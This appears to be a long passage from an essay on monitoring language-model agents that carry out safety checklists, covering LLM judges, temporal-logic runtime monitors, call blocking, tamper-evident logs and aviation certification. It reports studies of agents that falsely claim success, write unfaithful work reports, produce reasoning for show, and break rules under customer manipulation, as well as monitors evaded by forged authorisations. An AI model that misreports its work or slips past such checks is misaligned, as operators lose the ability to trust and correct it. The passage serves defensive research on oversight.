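A model's written reasoning may have little to do with its decision, even if nothing in it is false. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the program could often identify the answer long before the text revealed it, so much of the remaining reasoning was for show. On difficult, multi-step questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This makes a model's account weaker proof that it followed a fixed procedure, because reading a line and setting a switch is closer to easy recall than to a hard problem.

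OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone reading it is less able to detect misbehaviour.

Text written before an action can still predict the action well. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state each decision on a labelled line before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its stated decision only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract Haiku's decision from its free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 26%, mostly because the program picked up options the model had considered and rejected.

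The model's weak point was acting on the rule it had stated. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated its rule, which was to raise if its chance of winning exceeded the required chance by more than five points, but then decided only to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of 218 such departures, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule required. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut departures from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A model that reads out a checklist line correctly may therefore still reason its way out of following it, as deepseek-v4-pro did with the standby battery.

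### Asking a second model to judge

If the acting model's word is not enough, a second model could read the transcript and mark each step as done or missed. Lall and Liu (2025), in *Prompt-and-Check*, tested this on people. Ten licensed ship's officers each completed two 45-minute sessions in a simulator, dealing with a possible collision, an engine failure and a storm. The method had four stages:

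1. Speech-recognition software transcribed everything the officer said.
2. For each checklist item, a program selected the remarks made around the time of the relevant event.
3. It kept only the remarks whose meaning was close to that of the item.
4. A small language model decided whether the officer had completed the item, and quoted the remark that showed it.

Given only selected remarks from the transcript, the best model, LLaMA 3 8B, agreed with the experts' verdicts 93.6% of the time, weighted by the importance of each item. This is a good result for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. When it was given the whole transcript, agreement fell to 26.9%, worse than a coin toss. Selecting the remarks relied on a timetable of the simulated events, which would not be available in a real emergency.

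If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 93.6% of items would get all 14 steps of the Cessna list right in about 40% of runs. Lall and Liu also do not separate the two kinds of error, marking a skipped item as done and marking a completed item as skipped. A safety check has to catch skipped items, and if the officers completed nearly everything, a judge that always answered "done" would score well without catching any.

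A transcript could show whether these items were done because officers complete them by speaking, as when they notify port control of an engine failure. A transcript can't prove that a physical step was done, because a model can say the standby battery is off without having turned it off.

Judges do much worse when an agent has falsely claimed success. Advani had five language models judge a mixture of real and false successes from customer service, in several versions of the task. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best result was 64%. Showing the judges the full task specification did not help. Confident closing language swayed them, and they tended to treat an honest admission of failure as a worse sign than a false claim of success.

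A simple program that counted words and word pairs scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen. A company that reviewed a tenth of all runs would find 72% of the false successes if it used this program to choose them, but only 13% if it used the best judge, which is hardly better than picking at random. Half of the program's alarms would be false. The program also relies on habits of wording, which can change with the next model.

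This result qualifies another of Shin's claims, that no reader can reliably recover an agent's actions from its text alone. He is right that analysing a text cannot add information it lacks, but the text may contain statistical traces of a failure. People found these traces hard to use in Shin's own test, where nine people read only the agents' messages and their majority verdict correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed instructions.

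Smyth and colleagues gave their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, a narrower task. Software first worked out from the log which files the agent had opened, so the judge only had to interpret the report's claims and compare them with that list.

### Errors that the judge shares

Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong and a judge catches 90% of wrong steps, whatever their cause. Then 0.5% of steps are wrong and undetected. Now suppose half of the model's errors come from a belief the judge shares, so the judge misses all of those and still catches 90% of the rest. The undetected errors are then 2.5% of steps from the shared belief and 0.25% from other causes, for a total of 2.75%, more than five times as high. The judge's average accuracy on other people's transcripts would not reveal the difference.

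Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 study of a panel of nine models, estimates how many independent votes the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on almost none.

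Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different types of judge. None of these studies tested checklists, but in the cockpit benchmark three of four models made the same mistake with the overspeeding propeller, so any of the three would probably have approved that mistake if it had judged another.

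A judge that has the approved page can compare the action with the text, which should help when a model is wrong about the procedure. The page would help less if both models misclassify a live fire warning as an old one.

### What self-reports are good for

An agent's report is much more believable when it admits incomplete work or failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true share of false admissions could be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. An operator could sensibly stop a procedure whenever the model reports a problem, but the lack of such a report wouldn't prove that there was no problem.

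Reasoning text also helps people find faults. The Beihang researchers learned why Qwen3.7 Max had ended the run with the fire still burning from its written remark about a latched warning. The remark may not describe the full cause, but it gave them something specific to test, for example by changing the warning's label and running the task again.

Tying a claim to a tool result makes it testable, but the result has to support that particular claim. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported that everything was clean. That line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. The paper recommends placing the evidence next to the claim so that a reader can notice when the evidence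 doesn't support it.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes claims about actions from claims about outcomes. Software can link "I turned off the master switch" to the command that did it. "The fire is out" needs a link to a later reading that confirmed it, and the display could flag the claim if there is none. In the Cessna procedure, that flag should appear before the model opens the vents.

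### How crews check callouts

Human callouts are not proof either. In Berman's notes, a captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Surgery has the same problem. Shin cites a gap of 96.5 percentage points in audits of surgical checklists, close to the gap for the worst of his models.

A callout in a cockpit is also meant to give the other pilot a chance to object. That pilot can look at the switch instead of relying on the spoken answer. The check is imperfect because both pilots may expect the same setting, as the Helios crew apparently did with the pressurisation switch.

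Advani's data suggest that such access may also matter for software. In the airline and shop tasks, where only the agent could change the records, false claims of success made up 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the device, they made up 3%. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only the telecoms tasks allowed such checks, and they also differed from the others in other ways. If he is right, a second model should read the switch position directly, so that the evidence comes from the switch rather than the first model's report.

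## Checking the steps from outside the model

A separate program can check most of a procedure without reading the model's account of it. It needs the procedure written as exact rules, and a log of actions and sensor readings that the model did not write. Engineers call the program a runtime monitor when it checks steps during the run. It can also audit a finished run by reading the log one entry at a time, as *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) notes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, treats monitoring as a complement to mathematical proof, which is currently impractical for a whole system that contains a language model.

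### How software represents a rule

A programmer can write a rule as a state machine. To check that a pilot turns off the standby battery before opening the vents, the machine needs three states, "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". It starts in "waiting". From there, a log entry for turning off the battery moves it to "satisfied", an entry for opening the vents moves it to "violated", and any other entry leaves it in "waiting".

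The other way is temporal logic, which adds words about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In linear temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The formula *A* W *B* means that *A* must hold until *B* happens, or forever if *B* never happens.

While a run is in progress, most rules have no final verdict, so the monitor needs three possible answers. A rule is violated if no later events could satisfy it, satisfied if no later events could violate it, and undecided otherwise. Alamdari and colleagues compute the answer by rewriting each rule after every entry so that only the part still to be met remains. The rule is satisfied if this remainder becomes "true" and violated if it becomes "false". A state machine gives the same answers, but people can read the remainder, and software can add it to a model's prompt as a reminder.

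### A monitor for the electrical fire

Three rules show how this works on the Cessna list. They cover only some of its controls, and the other steps would need similar rules.

- **Order:** ¬(open vents) W (standby battery off). The pilot may not open the vents before turning off the standby battery.
- **Prohibition:** □((open vents or master switch on) → fire out). Whenever the pilot opens the vents or turns the master switch on, the fire must be out at that moment.
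- **Completion:** ¬(end) W (standby battery off), and the same for the master switch off, the vents closed and the avionics switch off. The run may not end until all four have happened.

"Open vents" and "master switch on" refer to moving the control, so vents that were already open at the start do not break any rule. "Fire out" takes its value from the latest reading and counts as false until there is one. If the monitor counted it as true by default, an aircraft without a sensor would pass every time.

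Here is a run that follows the procedure:

| Entry in the log | Order | Prohibition | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standby battery off | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. Master switch off | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3. Vents closed | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4. Avionics switch off | Satisfied | Undecided | Satisfied |
| 5. Reading: fire out | Satisfied | Undecided | Satisfied |
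| 6. Vents opened | Satisfied | Undecided | Satisfied |
| 7. Run ends | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The prohibition stays undecided until the end because the pilot could still break it. The next run is a simplified version of the one in which deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery armed:

| Entry in the log | Order | Prohibition | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Master switch off | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
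| 2. Vents closed | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3. Avionics switch off | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4. Reading: fire burning | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5. Vents opened | Violated | Violated | Undecided |
| 6. Master switch on | Violated | Violated | Undecided |
| 7. Run ends | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor detects the first two violations at entry 5, but it can't report the missing step until the run ends, because the model could still turn off the battery before then. The completion rule is still needed because the other two rules don't require any action, so a pilot who touched nothing would satisfy them.

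Small choices of wording also matter. If the prohibition applied only "until the fire is out", it would end at the first reading that showed no fire. If the wiring then caught fire again, the pilot could restore power without breaking the rule.

### The reading that the aircraft may not have

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly reports "violated" or "satisfied", provided that the facts it receives are correct and complete. A sensor can come close to providing such facts about switch positions, but Cessna's handbook lists no instrument that shows whether a fire is out.

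An aircraft could determine the state of the fire in several ways, but each weakens the proof. A smoke detector can miss insulation smouldering behind a panel if the smoke has not yet escaped. If the pilot reports the fire's state by pressing a button, the rule checks only that somebody pressed the button. Using a model to judge the fire from a camera or the pilot's description would bring back the unreliable judgment that the monitor was supposed to replace.

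A monitor can at least separate weak evidence from strong evidence. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. A component that only guesses can give only the "presumably" verdicts. The operator decides whether the software should refuse an action that presumably breaks a rule or refer it to a person. In a smoky cabin, refusing to open the vents would keep them closed because of a guess, so referring the action to the pilot would leave the decision with the person who makes it now.

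When a language model has to supply the facts, it seems to do better with one event at a time. Alamdari and colleagues had agents deliver packages, cook meals and take measurements in simulated worlds described in text, under rules about the order of events. Some language models then judged the whole log, while others only labelled what happened at each step and left the monitor to check the timing. Small models that labelled steps matched or beat leading models that judged whole logs. Models became much less accurate at reasoning about time when the events were further apart or there were more rules to check.

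The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because the researchers got the right answers by giving the same monitor perfect labels, so any mistake in writing the rules would count as correct. But the comparison still supports a sensible division of work, in which a model might decide whether a pilot's remark means the fire is out, and a program decides whether the vents opened too early.

### Turning a manual into rules

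Somebody has to write the rules, and a large manual may need hundreds. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, had a language model write them and a logic solver look for mistakes. Their aim was to create tests for agents rather than to monitor aircraft, but one of their six manuals was a guide to airline cabin safety. The method works as follows:

1. Software divides the manual into passages and records which ones refer to each other. It then selects a few passages, usually from two to four.
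2. The model, GPT-5.4, picks the tools relevant to those passages and invents a case. In one, an employee needs a computer monitor that is in stock.
3. The model writes checks for the case, such as calls the agent must make, calls it must not make, and the order of certain calls.
4. Separately, the model writes a small formal description of the same passages, with the conditions each tool requires and the changes it causes. The researchers call this the world model.
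5. Software converts both texts into formulas. A solver called Z3 searches for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes the checks but breaks a condition in the world model.
6. If Z3 finds one, a language model decides which of the two texts is wrong and proposes a correction in a restricted format. The search then runs again, for up to five rounds.
7. Z3 also searches in the other direction, for sequences that the world model allows and only a single check rejects. Such a check may be too strict, and a language model decides whether to delete it.
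8. People can review the cases that remain unresolved.

In the computer monitor example, the first checks required the agent to look at the stock and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't specify which came first. Z3 returned a sequence in which the agent assigned the worker first. This sequence passed the checks but violated the world model, so the software added a requirement that the agent look at the stock before assigning the worker.

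The method distinguishes two kinds of order rule that sound almost the same in English. "If the agent assigns a worker, it must have checked the stock first" allows a run in which the agent does neither, while "The agent must check the stock and then assign a worker" requires both. The order rule for the vents above is of the first kind. A person translating a checklist has to decide which kind of rule each such instruction is.

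When Z3 finds no conflicting sequence, it has proved that no sequence of up to 16 calls can pass the checks while breaking the conditions that the world model sets for the tools the checks mention. Z3 could miss a conflict that takes 17 or more calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51 calls per run in the Beihang cockpit. Anand and colleagues chose the 16-call limit because most of their tasks were short and the solver slowed down sharply on longer sequences.

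The proof also concerns only the two texts that the model wrote. If both misstate the manual in the same way, they agree and Z3 finds nothing wrong. Anand and colleagues say plainly that their method does not certify compliance with the original document. They read all the cases that passed and found none in which the model had invented the same falsehood twice, but they did find other faults:

- One manual, for a game in which the player treats patients, recommended food high in glucose for diabetes, with cookies as an example. The check accepted only cookies, although a passage outside the selection listed corn, yogurt and several other foods.
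- Some checks required an agent to book a flight from "New York", while the booking tool expected an airport code such as JFK.
- The cabin safety manual advised against telling passengers about a bomb threat. A ban on all announcements would have been too broad, and a ban on one exact sentence would have been useless, so no available check could express the rule.

The model generated 703 cases, of which 285 passed both the software's tests and the researchers' review. For the cabin safety manual, 43 of 164 passed. This low yield is acceptable for a benchmark, because its makers can discard the cases that fail, but an airline can't drop a checklist item just because nobody managed to formalise it.

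The surviving checks helped find faults in agents. Six models attempted every case five times and failed 10,895 checks. In 76% of these failures, the agent never made a call that the check depended on, usually a call to look something up. Agents were more likely to skip a required step than to take steps in the wrong order, so the completion rule is at least as important as the order rule.

### Blocking an action before it happens

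In the faulty run above, a monitor that only reports violations would have flagged two as the vents opened. A monitor placed between the model and the controls can block the command instead. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, Agent-C. When the model proposes a call, the software adds it to the trace so far and uses Z3 to check whether the extended trace could still comply with the rules. If not, the model has to propose something else. After a set number of failures, the software substitutes an error message that changes nothing.

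The researchers tested it on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark in which agents had earlier broken the rules while reaching the right result. They wrote its shop and airline policies as formal rules. One rule lets the agent open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

| Model and setting | Runs that obeyed the rules, without blocking → with blocking | Tasks completed within the rules, without blocking → with blocking |
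|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The 100% figures are not very surprising, because Kamath and colleagues prove that no call passes if it breaks the rules. Any lower figure would have meant a fault in the software or a difference between the rules and the scoring. The last column is more informative. Blocking more than doubled the weaker model's completed tasks, probably because a refused call gives it another chance. The stronger models gained less, and in the airline setting they still failed to complete more than half of their tasks.

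The system also worked when customers tried to get the agent to break the rules. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what these customers wanted in 29% of the tasks without blocking and in none with it.

Using a second language model to block calls worked much worse. When a judge model called DynaGuard did the blocking, Qwen3-32B followed the shop's rules in 77% of runs and completed only 9.6% of tasks, fewer than with no blocking. The judge failed to block many violations and apparently also hindered legitimate work.

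### False alarms and delay

Kekatos and colleagues measured false alarms more directly, on simulated agents that plan medical evacuations and military supplies. Their main example shows why a monitor must check the whole trace. An agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description, and then sends the aircraft across. Each call looks acceptable by itself, but a medical aircraft loses its protection if it carries ammunition.

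Their software tries each proposed call on a copy of its world model, checks the outcome, and carries out the call only if the rules allow it. In each of the two military settings, it stopped all nine planned attacks and allowed all nine legitimate missions. Based on those 18 legitimate missions alone, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also generated 400 randomised scenarios per setting, but from templates they had designed themselves.

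Checking a rule takes very little time. Kekatos and colleagues report times in microseconds per event, and *AgentSpec* (2025), which describes an earlier system for enforcing rules on agents, reports averages of 1.11 to 2.83 milliseconds. Enforcing the rules can still make the whole task take much longer. With Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues measured an average of 333 seconds per task without blocking, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. Since AgentSpec's own checks take milliseconds, most of its extra time probably comes from what the model does after a refusal. Agent-C's solver could also spend up to two minutes on a single question before giving up. A crew with failed engines can't wait that long, so a cockpit monitor would need rules simple enough to check within a fixed time.

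### What blocking cannot guarantee

Blocking guarantees that no forbidden action gets past the monitor, but it can't make the model take a necessary one. In the electrical fire, the monitor could keep the vents closed and the master switch off while the standby battery still powered the burning wire.

Adding the completion rule doesn't solve this. Software can prevent the model from declaring the run finished, and Agent-C similarly marks a run as safely ended only if it has met every duty. But the model can keep reading instruments, or repeat the same refused command until the software stops the run. Kekatos and colleagues note that their rules can't express a duty such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility. In their simulated missions, one in five episodes with a refusal did not reach an acceptable outcome.

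A deadline lets a monitor detect a missed step. If the standby battery must be off within 20 seconds of the alarm, the monitor can determine whether the rule was followed once the 20 seconds are over. A missed step leaves no command to block, so the monitor could instead alert the pilot, or hand-written software could move the switch.

Blocking can also prevent the right action. On US Airways 1549, a monitor that enforced the printed order would have refused the early start of the auxiliary power unit, a decision investigators endorsed. It therefore makes sense to block only actions that are dangerous in every foreseeable situation and to report the rest, with an override for the crew like the one on Boeing's electronic checklist.

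The guarantee depends on conditions that an aircraft may not meet. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the records while a call is under way. A shop database can satisfy this, but on an aircraft a fire can restart after the check and before the switch moves. All the relevant commands must also pass through the monitor. When Kekatos and colleagues attacked their own system, three tools for placing records got around one of the rules, and in another test a forged authorisation satisfied a duty that the agent had not met.

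### Making the record trustworthy

Even perfect rules are of little use if the log omits the information they need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules to the recorded runs of existing security benchmarks and found that the records mostly lacked approvals, timestamps and state changes. Without these, the rules did little more than flag risky types of action, which a keyword list could have done as well.

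Adding missing entries to a log helps only if they come from a reliable source. τ-bench requires the agent to get a customer's confirmation before some changes, but its log did not record this. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the confirmation. As described, the agent calls the tool itself, so the entry proves only that the agent reported a confirmation. Software that recognised the customer's own reply would provide better evidence.

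In a cockpit, the recorder should sit between the model and the controls and log each command, the position of the switch afterwards and, where possible, the effect, such as the current in the circuit. Kekatos and colleagues put their recorder in the same position so that it still logs events faithfully if someone has manipulated the agent. They also give all the effects of one call the same timestamp, because listing them one after another could make a time limit counted in steps expire too early.

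Investigators may then want to replay the run by feeding the logged commands into a simulator, as the Beihang cockpit allows. Replaying the model is harder, because small rounding differences can change its output. The log should therefore contain the model's exact input and output, so that investigators don't have to regenerate the output.

To reveal later changes, software can link the entries with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

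*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

If somebody alters the fifth entry, the fifth fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a recent one. An aircraft could send a copy to the ground every few seconds. The person could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last copy.

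A record of the actions also doesn't show which model chose them, which matters because an operator's test results apply to only one version. A fingerprint of the model's parameters identifies the version. In remote attestation, a secure chip signs a statement of which software it loaded. The statement should also cover the prompt and the surrounding program, since either can change what the same model does. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular output came from a particular model and input, but for large models such a proof has taken far more computation than running the model.

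| Technique | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in a simulator | The logged commands produce the logged result | Whether a real aircraft would have responded in the same way |
| Linked fingerprints with outside copies | Nobody changed the entries after the copy | Whether the entries were true and complete when the software wrote them |
| Remote attestation | Which model and program the computer loaded | Whether they followed the procedure |
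| Cryptographic proof of the computation | The output came from that model and that input | Whether the input was accurate and the output right |

None of these techniques would have revealed that the fire was still burning, because a tamper-proof log can still contain a false sensor reading.

### What is left for the learned part

If hand-written software controls the sequence and checks the steps, the model has much less to do. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of work on a robot doing simulated household tasks. A language model writes the plan, and software works through it in advance using a formal description of nine actions, such as grasping, opening and switching on. If the robot would try to grasp an object from too far away, the software can work out the correction from the unmet condition, so it fixes the plan without calling the model. The software also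 checks that the robot closes the containers it opened. It returns the plan to the model only when the correction depends on what the task means.

With the small model Qwen3-8B, this raised the success rate from 41.2% to 91.8% on single tasks and from 19.9% to 92.6% on instructions that combined several tasks. So ordinary software could prevent or repair most of the model's failures. The software works from the robot's information about the room, which Wang and colleagues keep separate from the room's actual state. The robot learns the actual state only by observing it.

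The Cessna list is simpler because its plan already exists. Software could store the 14 steps, move any switch that has a motor, and wait for a sensor to confirm each step. Three judgements would remain: whether this is an electrical fire, whether the fire is out, and whether the rest of the flight needs electrical power.

If the model makes only the three judgements, with 99% accuracy on each, and the software does everything else perfectly, 97% of runs succeed, compared with 87% when the model carries out all 14 steps at that accuracy. But these judgements are harder than setting a switch. At 90% accuracy on each, only 73% of runs would succeed. The monitor would miss most of the failures because it has no independent reading to compare with the model's answer.

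Separating the judgements makes them easier to test. Researchers could show a model thousands of cabins with and without a live fire and count its mistakes, without running the whole checklist each time. They could also count missed fires and false alarms separately, since opening the vents while a wire is still burning poses a different danger from waiting too long to open them.

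## What aviation certification would require

Before a learned system can be used in a cockpit, an aviation authority has to approve it, which requires evidence that it will work reliably on future flights. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions and a log that nobody can secretly alter would not be enough. With ordinary software, engineers provide much of this evidence by showing how they built the program. They can't do the same for a trained model, and testing is a poor substitute.

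### How engineers get ordinary cockpit software approved

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or misled the crew. The severity of that outcome determines how often it may happen and which level, from A to E, the software must meet. The targets below come from European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance for airliners.

| Effect of the failure | Typical meaning | Target per flight hour | Usual software level |
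|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | Below one in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few deaths or serious injuries | Below one in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | Below one in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Below one in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

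Guidance for small aircraft is more lenient. For a single-engine aircraft such as the Cessna 172S, the FAA accepts a target of one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, with software at level C.

These targets apply to a whole system, and developers don't calculate a failure rate for the software inside it. The software's level determines how much work they have to do and document. DO-178C, the 2011 industry standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for level A, 62 for level C and none for level E.

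Much of that work consists of linking each requirement to the code and the tests. For hand-written software that turns off the standby battery in an electrical fire, the links might look like this:

1. **Aircraft requirement:** the crew must be able to cut the power to a burning circuit.
2. **System requirement:** when the pilot starts the checklist, the equipment must turn off the standby battery.
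3. **Software requirement:** the program must command the switch to "off", and mark the line complete only when the sensor reads "off".
4. **Code:** a few lines send the command and read the sensor.
5. **Tests:** one test uses a working switch. Another holds the sensor at "armed", and the line must stay incomplete.

Engineers follow the links between requirements and code in both directions to find requirements that were never implemented and code that may do something no requirement calls for.

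At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens the vents only when a sensor shows no fire and the pilot agrees, three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. Engineers also test how software handles failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

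These certification steps would not reveal a requirement that was wrong from the start. For example, a program that ran the engine checklist from US Airways Flight 1549 exactly as printed could have passed every test, even though the checklist was designed for engine failure at high altitude and the plane lost thrust at low altitude.

### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Nobody can identify the part of a language model that carries out a given checklist step, such as turning off the standby battery. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, says that when a developer trains a component instead of designing it, the links between its requirements and its inner workings "are broken". Its example is a neural network whose arithmetic nobody can trace to a higher requirement. That network has thousands of weights, while large language models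 have billions.

Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help much, because nearly every input passes through the same multiplications. One test can run most of the program and reveal almost nothing about what the model will do with the next input. According to the FAA, engineers may also be unable to list the ways a trained component can fail, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour beforehand.

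With NASA and industry, the agency has been studying a more general way to argue that a system is safe, based on three properties:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do matches what people need it to do.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description requires, in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system can do is harmless.

The FAA calls innocuity, which means that anything in a system beyond its requirements must be harmless, the largest challenge for AI. Developers of conventional software can delete code that no requirement calls for. A language model has many abilities and beliefs that its job in the cockpit doesn't require, and nobody knows how to remove them all. In the Beihang cockpit simulation, one such belief, that a standby battery should stay armed, kept the fire burning.

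EASA's approach to certifying trained components is learning assurance, the planned activities by which a developer shows a regulator that a component meets its requirements. Aviation Today (2021) reported on the first version of this approach. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA draws a W because the developer also has to manage the training data, train the model and verify what it learned.

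For a network that recognises smoke in camera images, a developer could specify the cabins, lighting and kinds of smoke to cover, collect and label images of them, keep some aside for testing, and check that the finished software behaves like the model it came from. Doing the same for a language model is much harder. An avionics company that buys one from an AI company can't show that the billions of pages of training text were suitable for a cockpit, because it didn't choose them and probably can't see them.

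### What testing can prove

If nobody can trace the model's behaviour to its requirements, testing has to carry more of the argument. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent and typical of the conditions it will face. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a result still allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

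(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Each model in the Beihang cockpit made 219 runs, and every model made at least one mistake. Even 219 runs without a mistake would not have been enough to show a failure rate below 1.4%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure | Time at one run per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 219 | Under 4 hours |
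| One in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 2 days |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 6 years |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that no practical amount of testing can establish that software fails as rarely as aviation requires. The paper also rejected running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates together. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and proving independence would take just as much testing. The same objection applies to votes among language models, several of which would have shut down the same healthy engine.

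Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If the only thing known about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, then a simple calculation that starts from no opinion about its failure rate gives the chance of another *s* hours without failure as

P = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run without failure for a given time, such as a thousand hours, has only an even chance of running that long again without failure.

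Regulators therefore rely on traceability, inspection and disciplined development instead of asking developers to prove by testing that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Nobody has proved that these methods achieve the target. A supporter of learned systems could fairly call this a double standard, but ordinary avionics software has been in service for decades, and when investigators discover a fault in it, they can usually find and correct the faulty line of code.

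Thousands of simulated aircraft can run at once, which weakens the 1993 argument a little. But the simulated flights must also be typical of real ones, which is harder to achieve. To support a failure rate of one in a billion, a simulator would have to reproduce events so rare that nobody has seen them, and an error in the simulator would affect every run.

An emergency assistant also has an advantage, because it works only when something has gone wrong. Suppose that a certain fire occurs once in a million flight hours and that a wrong action by the assistant would then be catastrophic. If the assistant fails in a share *q* of these fires, the rate of catastrophes is

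(one in a million) × *q*

Staying below one in a billion requires *q* to be below one in 1,000, and about 3,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show this. The calculation holds only if the assistant can do no harm on ordinary flights, which a hand-written lock on the controls could ensure. The runs also have to include the smoke, failed sensors and lost power that a real fire may cause.

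### What changes after a model update

When engineers change a conventional program, they can trace the change to the affected requirements and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a model can change its behaviour anywhere, so none of the old evidence is obviously still valid, and the count of error-free runs has to restart from zero.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log three million hours annually. A year without a failure would support a failure rate of one per million hours. If the manufacturer replaces the model every six months, no version logs more than 1.5 million hours, which would support a rate of two per million hours at best.

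Developers can carry over some evidence from an old version to a new one by running both on the same cases. If the two versions take the same actions in all of 3,000 representative cases, then at 95% confidence they differ in no more than about one case in 1,000, and the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most that much. This bound is useful for modest targets but far too loose for a target of one failure in a billion. The comparison is still necessary, because some newer models did worse than their predecessors in both the office and cockpit tests.

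The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance again. The FAA treats learning systems as a research topic because nobody can approve each version of a system that changes in flight.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) makes a similar distinction in *The CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024), writing that a frozen model "can be considered a deterministic system". This overstates how deterministic a language model is, because its actions can vary between runs even when its parameters are fixed. An applicant would also have to fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic.

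### The rules in late 2026

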